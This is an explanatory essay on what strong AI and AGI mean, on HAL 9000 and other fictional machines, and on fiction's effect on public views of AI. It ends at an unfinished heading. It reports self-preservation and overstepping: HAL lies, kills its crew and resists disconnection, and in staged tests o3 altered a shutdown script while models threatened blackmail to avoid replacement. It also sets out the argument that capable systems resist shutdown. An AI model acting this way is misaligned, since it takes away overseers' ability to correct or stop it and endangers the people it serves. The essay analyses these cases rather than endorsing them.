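# Strong AI: what science fiction depicts, what it would require, and why law struggles to define it

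## What "strong", "general" and "narrow" AI mean

In popular use, "strong AI" means a machine with roughly human intelligence, able to handle about the same range of cognitive tasks as a person. Researchers and companies mostly call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, filtering spam or planning routes, however well it performs them. Philosophers, however, use "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and does not merely simulate one.

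No definition of AGI is generally accepted. People disagree about which tasks count, how well a machine must do them and how to test it. The idea has still steered trillions of dollars of investment. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026 that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

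According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *AI*, most science-fiction writers would agree that a machine must be self-aware to count as an AI. Early stories tended not to explain how machines became self-aware. A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, first serialized in 1945, has a giant Games Machine that assesses job applicants and assigns careers. An expert system (a program that applies rules gathered from specialists) could do that work, but van Vogt's machine also has intelligence and a will of its own, and so apparently does a portable lie detector in the same book. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), people keep expanding a computer to handle more tasks until it "wakes up".

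This familiar picture makes four claims about the machine. It has breadth, so it can turn to almost any task. It performs at a high level, about as well as a capable person or better. It has autonomy, so it acts without someone directing each step. And it has a mind, with understanding and perhaps experience behind its behavior. Heinlein's computer has all four properties, but a machine can easily have some without the others. A thermostat can run a heating system for years with nobody directing it, and a chess program can beat every human player, but neither can do anything else.

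### Where the words came from

The distinction between "weak" and "strong" AI is only about the mind. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, one that lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI holds that the right program literally gives a computer understanding and other mental states, and that the program thereby explains how people think. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had no objection to weak AI. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands no Chinese.

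Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a man in a story orders a hamburger, gets it burned and storms out without paying, the program could print the answer a person would give when asked whether he ate it, although the answer isn't in the story. The program was very narrow, but Searle's question has little to do with breadth. A computer that understood one restaurant story in virtue of its program would be strong AI in his sense even if it could do nothing else, while a machine that outperformed every human at every task without understanding anything would not.

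The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would make military confrontations between rough equals unstable. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Such systems did not have to copy the brain's design or be "conscious". Leaving out consciousness makes sense for his argument, because a machine that can organize a mine, pilot an airplane or plan a battle shifts the balance of power whether or not it has experiences.

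People who had not read Gubrud coined the phrase again a few years later. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalled that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much love it but used it anyway. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, date the coinage slightly earlier, to 2001.

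Goertzel also explained why he didn't choose "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using for much the same idea. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and calling existing systems weak seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built them, especially since those systems included the chess champion Deep Blue. Searle had also given the term a different meaning.

Kurzweil's usage spread regardless. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, quoted a Forbes essay of that August in which Kurzweil contrasted "narrow" AI, which equals or exceeds people at specific tasks, with "strong" AI, "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". This gave Searle's term Gubrud's meaning. The term had named a thesis about whether programs can have minds, but now it described the range of a machine's abilities. Kurzweil could attach a hardware forecast to this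 new sense, and he expected that by around 2020 $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match the brain. Readers have since had to work out from context which sense a writer intends, and sometimes the context doesn't make it clear. The SF Encyclopedia entry requires an AI to be self-aware and then, two sentences later, explains "strong AI" as artificial intelligence comparable to a human's.

The meaning of "AGI" has never been quite settled. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. The book that brought the word into use therefore restored some of the requirements for a mind and independence that Gubrud had left out. More recently, the level of ability that people associate with AGI has risen too.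 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, or else are asking whether the machine has a soul. Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" and sees no special reason for machines to stop there.

### Breadth and level

Separating breadth (the range of tasks a system can do) from level (how well it does them) clears up much of the confusion. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that produce text, such as the early versions behind ChatGPT), which were barely articulate but general.

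*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, contains the best-known grid of this kind. Its columns are "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Its rows compare a system with people, and above the lowest row those people are adults who have the relevant skill. A program for writing English, for example, is compared only with people fluent in English. The grid's examples date from September 2023, and those in the general column are now out of date.

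| Level | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go) | None |
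| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this cell is superintelligence |

A general system's row depends on the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, not on its best performance. Morris and colleagues could therefore rate the chatbots of 2023 as competent at short essays and simple coding but still place them in the bottom row overall. (They do not count calculator software as AI, but this does not affect Musser's point about the axes.) They suggest that many older ideas of AGI correspond best to the "competent" general cell. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree on all the facts about a system but have different cells in mind.

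The grid divides level into grades but treats breadth as all or nothing, a complaint that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) traces to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. A system in the top grade can do everything in the human cognitive repertoire across all domains. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel argued that no system with realistic resources can be general without limit, and that humans are unlikely to be the maximum. He also offered a practical sign of narrowness, which is that a narrow system typically needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it to maintain its performance after even a small change in context or specification. For example, engineers would have to rework a spam filter before it could sort invoices.

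Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in the test and what share of them a system must manage. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, because individual people also fail at many tasks. Scored definitions of AGI have since tried to settle both questions. Until they are settled, two people can accept the grid and still place the same system differently on it.

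### How a text predictor became general

A language model assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next in a text. Its developers start with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and train it on a huge amount of writing. The network predicts the next word at each point in the writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the actual next word a little more probable. Developers then train the model further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The model writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

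Training on a single task, such as chess, tends to produce a narrow system, but Agüera y Arcas argues, as Musser reports, that predicting the next word is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Suppose a sentence begins "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at". Grammar narrows the next words to a time or a place, and some familiarity with timetables favors a time later that morning. To put most of the probability on 10:15, the network has to do something equivalent to addition. Training pushes the network toward whatever lowers its error, and because people write about nearly everything, that includes some chemistry, law and computer code, and some sense of what a character in a story is likely to believe.

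The other half of the explanation is that instructions are also text. A request and its answer form a passage like any other, so a user can give the model a new task by describing it or showing a few worked examples, without changing the network's values. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave the example of asking for "equiantonyms", which they defined in the request as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They argue that this ability separates general systems from narrow ones. In their view, even a model trained on many tasks at once is narrow if it works only within the tasks its engineers had in mind. In-context learning extends the range to any task a user can describe.

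Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded from this in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI had already arrived. The models of the day covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, handled images as well as text, worked in dozens of languages and followed instructions. They also invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged these flaws but compared the models to ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and later computers of the same kind were better, but people now recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it with loops and conditional steps, which its predecessors lacked.

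Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, rejected the conclusion within about a week. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed it among breathless predictions going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently thought that computer vision would take a summer. Past failed forecasts are a reason for caution, but they are weak evidence of whether a given system is general. Marcus's deeper objection, which the essay quotes, is that such models have no idea what they are saying, and that a robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would treat the prediction that a design will fail as an empirical claim, which is refuted if a system with that design passes a well-constructed test. But they see no reason to accept a rule that a system must have a certain design to count as AGI, whatever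 it can do.

This sorting does not answer an objection from Morris and colleagues. They agreed that breadth is essential but argued that it must be combined with a measure of performance. In their view, a model that writes code or does mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough. A program that accepts any question and answers at random has unlimited but worthless breadth, so anyone who calls a system broad has already assumed some minimum level at which a task counts as done. Breadth and performance are therefore less independent than the calculator and the chatbot suggest. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set the minimum low, and most of their critics set it higher.

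As models improved, the objection from unreliability lost much of its force. In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in a Nature commentary that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Others disagree for different reasons. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. He said it would be more compact than a human, would have read far less and would learn much better. Part of this is a requirement about design. But how much a system must read before it can do something new is also a fact about what it can do, and Bach has found a difference here between people and language models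 that a test of skills already learned would miss.

### Mind, creativity and autonomy

Most people who write these definitions choose to leave out the question of mind. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add that no theory of consciousness would change a system's measured competence at any task. This approach is reasonable for measuring competence, but neither axis of the grid shows whether a machine understands anything or can suffer.

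Psychologists commonly define creativity as producing things that are both new and of high quality. Burnell and colleagues caution that quality is subjective and varies by field, and that newness and quality may just be features of intelligent behavior in general.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction. Choosing how to reach a goal that someone else has set is a different and lesser form of autonomy than choosing the goal.

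Some definitions of AGI include autonomy, as Goertzel and Pennachin's did and OpenAI's charter does with the phrase "highly autonomous systems". Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool that a person fully controls, through a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but designers and users still choose the level, and they could decide never to let an AGI act alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, rates this separation highly because it lets anyone judging a claim see exactly what part autonomy plays in it.

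In everyday technical use, "agent" means something more modest than the top of that scale. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and run in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model predicts its next step. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that this has an awkward consequence, because the intelligence that testers credit to a model then depends on the equipment around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

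## HAL 9000: a fictional machine taken apart

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film by the director Stanley Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake for the voyage to Jupiter, and three others are in hibernation. HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail, but when Bowman brings the part inside, neither man can find a fault. They shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole on a spacewalk, switches off the hibernating men's life support and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory modules one by one while HAL tells him it is afraid.

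Like Heinlein's computer, HAL is highly capable across a broad range of tasks, acts with considerable autonomy, and at least appears to have a mind. Some of its abilities proved far easier to build than others.

In Clarke's novel, published the same year, HAL starts work on January 12, 1997 (1992 in the film). David Stork, who studied pattern recognition at Stanford, marked the novel's date by editing *HAL's Legacy*, a book in which specialists compared HAL's abilities with the machines of the day. The book is a good record of what well-informed people expected at the time. Stork's *HAL Origins*, an overview of the chapters, reports a consensus that nothing in principle prevented AI, but very little agreement about why nobody had built it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and an adviser on the film, thought that researchers had moved on too early to practical problems such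 as chess and speech. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2001), in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, reports that he expected something like HAL in "between four and four hundred years".

### What HAL can do

HAL deals with the crew mostly by talking, which requires a machine to turn sound into words, work out what they mean in context and answer in a natural voice. *2001 Double Take*, an article in Wired (Garfinkel, 1997), reported that the dictation programs on sale that year could recognize more than 60,000 words, but the speaker had to pause after each one. AT&T had needed more than 40 years of research to build a telephone system that recognized six expressions, among them "collect" and "operator". Garfinkel expected computers to match HAL's speech recognition by 2001. Stork was more doubtful, because telling "their" from "there" takes some grasp of the sentence. An actor voiced HAL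 in the film, but Stork thought a machine would have to understand what it was saying to sound convincing.

Phones now transcribe continuous speech from almost anyone, and synthetic voices regularly pass for human ones. Both abilities came from training neural networks on huge numbers of recordings.

Kubrick included the lip-reading scene over the objections of Clarke, who thought that a picture of a speaker's face held too little information. Video helps a machine that also has audio, since "me" and "knee" sound alike but look different. Stork built systems that combined the two, and Hubbard (1997), in his *Review of HAL's Legacy*, reports that this reduced errors by 10 to 50 percent. Lip-reading without sound is harder because "pat", "bat" and "mat" look nearly identical, so the reader has to guess from context. Garfinkel thought that computers might get the gist of a conversation this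 way within ten years, but it took about twice as long. In 2016 a system from Oxford and Google DeepMind, trained on BBC television, transcribed silent clips more accurately than a professional lip-reader.

HAL's other visual feats looked almost as remote. HAL recognizes one of the hibernating crew in a sketch by Bowman, and realizes that Bowman has gone outside without his helmet. Takeo Kanade, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, told Garfinkel that a program could recognize a particular helmet "but not 'helmet' in general". Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene, such as Grand Central Station at rush hour, would be one of the last cognitive tasks that computers performed well, but ordinary chatbots could do it by 2023.

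In chess, by contrast, the experts expected success and got it almost at once. A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions. Early researchers had tried to copy how grandmasters recognize patterns on the board, but fast search worked better. Stork thought that a computer might well be the world's best player by 2001, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997. Dr. Dobb's reports that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, nevertheless wrote in his chapter on how humans and computers play differently that a chess computer with HAL's capabilities was still decades away. Deep Blue could find winning moves but, unlike HAL, couldn't talk about them. HAL beats Poole with a combination that Kubrick took from a 1913 game between people, and then thanks him for an enjoyable game.

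HAL also makes plans, which include testing the suspect antenna part, searching for extraterrestrial life and murdering the crew. A planner has to split a goal into smaller ones, anticipate obstacles and go back when a step fails. In 1997 programs still struggled to do this with toy blocks, and Stork added that HAL wasn't especially good at it either. HAL's plan to murder the crew fails because it doesn't anticipate that Bowman will cross from the pod to the airlock without a helmet. AI agents now plan long software tasks and revise their plans as they work. A failed step in these tasks often produces an error message within seconds, but a plan that depends on what a frightened person will do next can't be checked that quickly.

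Most of these abilities depended on common sense, the ordinary knowledge that people rarely state. Douglas Lenat told Garfinkel that it accounted for almost all the difference between HAL and a desktop PC. His company had spent 13 years typing such knowledge into a database called Cyc, which by then held more than 2 million assertions, including that once you are dead, you stay dead. Cyc could work out that the planes are flying in "Fred saw the planes flying over Zürich", but that Fred is flying in "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zürich". It could not learn on its own, but Lenat hoped that with enough knowledge entered by hand it would begin to learn by reading, perhaps by 2001.

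The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that this would work. In his chapter, which MIT Press reissued online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), he estimated that entering enough knowledge to create HAL would take hundreds of person-centuries. He considered Cog more promising. Cog was a humanoid robot at MIT whose builders planned to give it a childhood of playing with real objects and making friends. Ray Kurzweil wanted to scan a human brain and copy it.

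Language models took none of these routes. They got their working knowledge of planes and mountains from predicting text. Clarke's novel came closer to this than most of the experts did. HAL's makers grow an artificial brain from neural networks, in much the same way a human brain develops, and HAL learns perfect English during "the fleeting weeks of his electronic childhood". Dr. Dobb's said in 2001 that neural networks had been somewhat popular in the 1980s but were hard to use commercially and had never attracted a wide following.

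Garfinkel predicted that machines would understand language in 10 to 30 years, and ChatGPT was released within that range, in late 2022. Whether ChatGPT fulfilled the prediction depends on what "understand" means. Stork warned that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, had convinced naive users with a few simple tricks. Current models are much harder to dismiss as tricks because they can answer new questions about Fred and his mountains, but Searle's objection does not depend on the quality of the answers.

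Running a ship takes less of this than one might expect. The Voyager probes had already toured the outer planets, guided largely by their own computers. The job requires reliability above all. The two chapters on hardware concluded that engineers could soon build a machine of HAL's size and keep it working through a long mission. Their conclusions about software were less confident. Spacecraft engineers still prefer conventional programs that they can test thoroughly, and a program can regulate cabin pressure without being able to hold a conversation.

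HAL, however, claims that its series is "foolproof and incapable of error". Dennett considers this the weakest point in Clarke's story. The H in HAL stands for "heuristic", a rule of thumb that saves time by leaving some possibilities unexamined, so it must sometimes be wrong. Alan Turing made much the same point in 1946, when he said that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent.

HAL's job includes monitoring the crew's psychology. When it tells Bowman that it finds the mission odd, he guesses that it is working on its crew psychology report. By 1997 computers could recognize surprise, fear, disgust, anger, happiness and sadness in faces, according to the computer-vision chapter that Hubbard summarizes. Rosalind Picard of MIT proposed adding tone of voice and heart rate to detect states such as frustration. But recognizing an expression is much easier than knowing what someone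 thinks, since people can smile when they are bored. Language models infer thoughts from text, and can often identify what a character in a story wrongly believes. HAL can use both the crew's words and their faces, as well as what it has learned from months of living with the same few people.

The last two abilities make HAL frightening. A computer can easily withhold information, as a bank's website does when someone types the wrong password. But HAL has to keep track of what the crew already know and choose remarks that stop them from learning more. Dennett calls the underlying capacity higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires. He saw little sign of it in Deep Blue. He thought that moral responsibility requires this capacity and that the opportunity to deceive comes with it, so a machine that could sincerely say "I want to help you" could also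 lie about wanting to help.

To resist being switched off, a machine has to represent the possibility of a shutdown, have some aim that a shutdown would defeat, and have a means of preventing it. It doesn't have to be afraid. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it, and a machine with no feelings could act on that reason.

Real models have shown both behaviors in staged tests. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes altered a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of math problems. The same year Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. Many threatened to reveal an executive's affair after learning that he planned to replace them. The testers designed these situations to leave few harmless options, so the results are better evidence that models can behave this way than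 of how often they do in ordinary use.

### The doors, the air and the orders

HAL's intelligence explains how it discovers the plan to disconnect it, but the killings also depend on what it controls. The ship's designers have given one computer control of the pods, the doors and the life support of three unconscious men, and apparently nobody on board can overrule it from an ordinary control panel. A much less intelligent machine with the same control could kill the same people. Dennett opens his chapter with a robotic arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan that killed a repairman in 1981 by pushing him against a milling machine. The arm had no awareness of the repairman, who had entered its workspace without following the instructions for shutting it down.

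Suppose instead that HAL had kept all its intelligence but could only talk. It could still have lied to the crew, and perhaps talked one of them into something fatal, but it could not have locked Bowman out or stopped anyone's breathing. Bowman survives because the emergency airlock has a manual control that HAL can't operate. A similar control on the pod bay doors would have let him in despite HAL's refusal to open them.

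The film leaves HAL's motive unclear, but the novel explains it through HAL's orders. Mission Control has told HAL the true purpose of the voyage, to follow up the discovery of an alien object on the moon, and has ordered it to hide this from Bowman and Poole. HAL's basic purpose is to report information accurately. Clarke describes a "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" that slowly undermines HAL until it begins to make mistakes and, like a neurotic, cannot see them. When the humans then threaten to disconnect HAL, it believes it would be unconscious forever, because it has no concept of being switched off and on again. In the sequel *2010* (1982), HAL's designer restates the problem as a contradiction in its programming. If the crew were dead, HAL would have nobody to lie to and could obey both instructions.

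In the film, Mission Control's 9000 computer on Earth, a twin of HAL, concludes that HAL is wrong about the antenna. This fits the account above, because the twin is presumably just as intelligent but doesn't have to deceive a crew.

Some critics dislike Clarke's explanation. A reviewer in Creative Computing (1983) wrote that HAL stood for the danger that a thinking machine might go insane without anyone noticing, and that any attempt to make its acts rational "desecrates HAL's original meaning". The essay *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* treats HAL as what alarmists feared Deep Blue might become, a general intelligence that is "self-interested and pitiless". The film supports both readings about as well as it supports Clarke's.

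In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, Ford and Hayes (1997) accept that the lying caused the breakdown but also blame HAL's design. Its makers had given it something like human emotions so that it could be part of the crew. When Bowman caught it in a small lie, mutual suspicion grew in the ship's closed society until HAL became paranoid. Without social feelings, it would have had no friendships to betray. Ford and Hayes recommend building tools, such as Deep Blue, that have real intellectual power but no agenda of their own. They point out that nobody criticizes a tool for being bad at a job it wasn't made to do.

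That advice was easier to follow in 1997, when useful programs were narrow. Today's general models learn from human writing and have conversational manners, so they are closer to HAL in this respect than to Deep Blue. They differ even more from Deep Blue when they run as agents, because Deep Blue only returned chess moves.

HAL's case, as Clarke explains it, suggests that intelligence alone does not lead to rebellion. Being good at chess or grammar does not give a machine a wish to be free. People gave HAL incompatible orders and lethal equipment, while its equally intelligent twin stayed harmless.

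A better argument for worrying doesn't depend on such a wish. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the machine off first, so a capable system, even one that sorts invoices, has some reason to prevent a shutdown unless its designers have given it a stronger reason to allow one. A more intelligent system is better at recognizing this and finding ways to act on it. Conflicting instructions can also arise in ordinary products. A company that tells a customer-service model to be honest but never to mention a product's defects has given it a smaller version of HAL's conflict. A weak model will probably answer clumsily, but a stronger one may find a way to satisfy both instructions that the company never considered, as HAL did.

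### Robots, Colossus, Skynet and Samantha

Most of the best-known fictional machines that turn on people get their power the same way HAL does. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers made of something like flesh. Factories sell them by the thousand, and governments use them as soldiers. They rise up and kill nearly everyone after a scientist makes some of them more like people, a cause that fits Ford and Hayes's argument. Colossus, in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel and its film adaptation, is an American defense computer that quickly becomes self-aware and, according to SF Encyclopedia, is more sympathetic to its Soviet counterpart than to humanity. It can dictate terms to both governments because its makers gave it control of nuclear missiles and sealed it off from human interference. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, also gets its weapons from the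 American military, and it starts a nuclear war when its operators try to turn it off.

Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), controls nothing dangerous. She sorts her owner's email, becomes his girlfriend and grows intellectually faster than he can follow. Eventually she admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. She does not rebel violently, but she and the other operating systems then leave, which nobody had planned for.

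The machines in these stories tend to share three attributes. The machine is usually one individual with a continuous life. It wants things that people want, such as survival, power, love or revenge. And it often wakes up suddenly. Musser notes that the *Terminator* films give a date for Skynet's awakening, August 29, 1997. In Fredric Brown's story "Answer" (1954), the machine wakes when engineers link all the computers in the universe, and in Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" (1965), the world's telephone network wakes up. HAL is an exception to this third attribute, since it has teachers and a childhood of sorts.

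Real systems differ on all three points. A company trains one model and runs many copies of it at once, and two copies with different instructions may work for opposite sides of a negotiation. Ending one conversation leaves the model untouched, so it isn't obvious what "survival" would refer to. Dennett anticipated this when he wrote that manufacturers could copy a finished HAL as easily as a compact disc. Samantha, with her thousands of conversations, is closer to this than HAL is, although the film still treats her as a single person hiding something from her boyfriend.

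Present systems are also less like characters with lifelong ambitions, because each user gives them a new goal to work on. But training also leaves them with general tendencies, such as agreeing with the user or persisting with a task, that nobody requested for the job. The o3 test described above involved math problems the model had to finish, not a plan for liberation.

Their abilities are also more uneven than HAL's and harder to separate. Bowman removes HAL's higher functions one at a time and leaves the ship running. Brain damage can similarly destroy a person's language but leave the ability to do math or play chess. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Goertzel, who had been using OpenAI's Astra, said in the same article that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it still lacked a creative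 spark.

Developers train a model over weeks or months, test it and release it, and no step in this process corresponds to awakening. New abilities can still surprise the people who trained it, but they show up as rising scores and unexpected successes on particular tasks.

### Does fiction mislead people about AI?

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will fulfill their desires but fear that humans will then have no use for one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them. Samantha belongs to the third pair. The robots of *R.U.R.*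 begin in the second, as cheap labor, and end in the fourth.

Control links each hope to its fear. In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal explained why the two come together so reliably. A companion or a loyal general needs humanlike qualities to do the job well, and those same qualities would let it refuse. This applies well to HAL, whose makers wanted a colleague, but less well to a machine that designs drugs, which could extend people's lives without humanlike qualities.

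The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reached similar conclusions by a different method. The society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops in 2017 and 2018 for more than 150 experts, including computer scientists, literary scholars and journalists. One analysis presented there drew on over 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or its loss, was a recurring theme in films about AI. The participants also noted how often fictional AI has a human body, frequently a muscular male or a conventionally beautiful female one, and how often the stories are extreme. Some of the reasons are practical. Actors have bodies, plots need conflict, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. The workshops covered only the English-speaking West, with a focus on Britain. According to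 the report, Japanese fiction more often shows AI as a friend or a tool than as a servant.

Counting themes shows what audiences have been offered but not how much a film changes their beliefs, on which evidence is more limited. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) concludes from earlier research that external narratives shape people's views of AI more than rational analysis of their own experience does. Those narratives include news coverage as well as stories, so the paper doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. More than a billion people now use AI, so personal experience may also matter more than it did when that research was done.

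There is at least some evidence of direct influence. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are a storytelling device. Her colleague Beth Singler argues in the same piece that most AI stories are written by and for young white men, and that this directly affects what researchers work on.

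Critics say fiction directs attention to the wrong things. The Royal Society argued that utopian stories create expectations that the technology can't meet, and that the disappointment then damages public confidence. Frightening stories may lead governments to regulate implausible robots and neglect biased decisions by ordinary software. Public debate about jobs suffers when people picture robots replacing workers one for one, since much of the disruption may come from new kinds of business. Some AI researchers also criticized these depictions. Roger Schank, who had built the story-reading programs that Searle discussed, wrote in *HAL's Legacy* that HAL was an unrealistic conception of an intelligent machine. Dr. Dobb's quotes him as saying it was good news that many in his field had become sophisticated enough "to stop imagining HAL-like machines".

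Defenders of fiction can point to the discussions it prompts. A scenario with characters makes a conflict between two instructions much easier to grasp than a technical description does, and it lets people argue about a design before anyone has built it. The Royal Society report itself lists this as a benefit. One of its examples is nuclear power, where some workshop participants thought that early fears had partly helped, because they encouraged engineers to build safety into their working culture. *HAL's Legacy* is another example. The film gave specialists who disagreed about nearly everything a common list of abilities to debate, and Dennett used HAL to test ideas about guilt.

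Both sides are right about different parts of HAL. The film is poor evidence of what a machine will feel, because an actor supplied HAL's voice and a novelist invented its neurosis. It is much more useful for considering who controls the doors, what happens when orders conflict, and whether the crew can switch the computer off. Those questions arise for any capable system with access to equipment, whether or not it resembles a person.

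Judgments about which stories are unrealistic can also go out of date. In 2018, the Royal Society warned that many AI narratives were about things "decades if not centuries away" and said that human-like AI might never be possible. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published their essay on the arrival of AGI five years later.

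## Data's hearing in Star Trek: does strong AI need a mind?

"The Measure of a Man", a February 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is about a machine whose abilities nobody disputes. Data, an android (a robot in human form), is an officer on the starship Enterprise. The scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take him apart to learn how to build more like him. Maddox promises to reassemble him with his memories intact, but Data suspects that he would keep the facts and lose the flavor of the experiences. He refuses, and when Starfleet, the service they both belong to, orders him to comply, he resigns. Maddox argues that Data is Starfleet's property and, like the ship's computer, cannot resign.

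Philippa Louvois, the legal officer at the nearest base, rules for Maddox. Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, demands a full hearing, and because Louvois is short of staff, she makes Data's friend William Riker argue Maddox's side. Riker has Data bend steel with his bare hands, removes Data's forearm and finally switches him off (DeCandido, *Star Trek* rewatch, 2011). He argues that Data's responses come from "an elaborate software program written by a man" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*).

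Picard accepts that Data is a machine but says that people are machines too, of a different type. He then asks Maddox to define sentience, and Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Maddox concedes that Data is intelligent, since Data can learn and cope with new situations. To show self-awareness, Picard asks Data what he is doing, and Data answers that he is taking part in a hearing that will determine his rights and perhaps his life. Nobody can say how to measure consciousness. Louvois admits that she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one herself. She rules that Data is not property and has "the freedom to choose".

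Her ruling therefore leaves the third criterion open and gives Data the benefit of the doubt. Picard has persuaded her that wrongly ruling against Data would be the much worse mistake, because Maddox hopes to make thousands of Datas, who would be slaves if they turned out to be conscious.

Picard's demonstration of self-awareness looks weaker now than it did in 1989. A chatbot given a description of the hearing could easily produce Data's answer, partly because people have written many speeches like it. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt quality of an experience. The Conversation's *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off?* applies this distinction to Data and illustrates it with blindsight, a condition in which people report seeing nothing on one side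 but can pick up a pen there when asked. Data's answers are good evidence of access consciousness, but Louvois could not determine whether he also felt anything.

### The Chinese room

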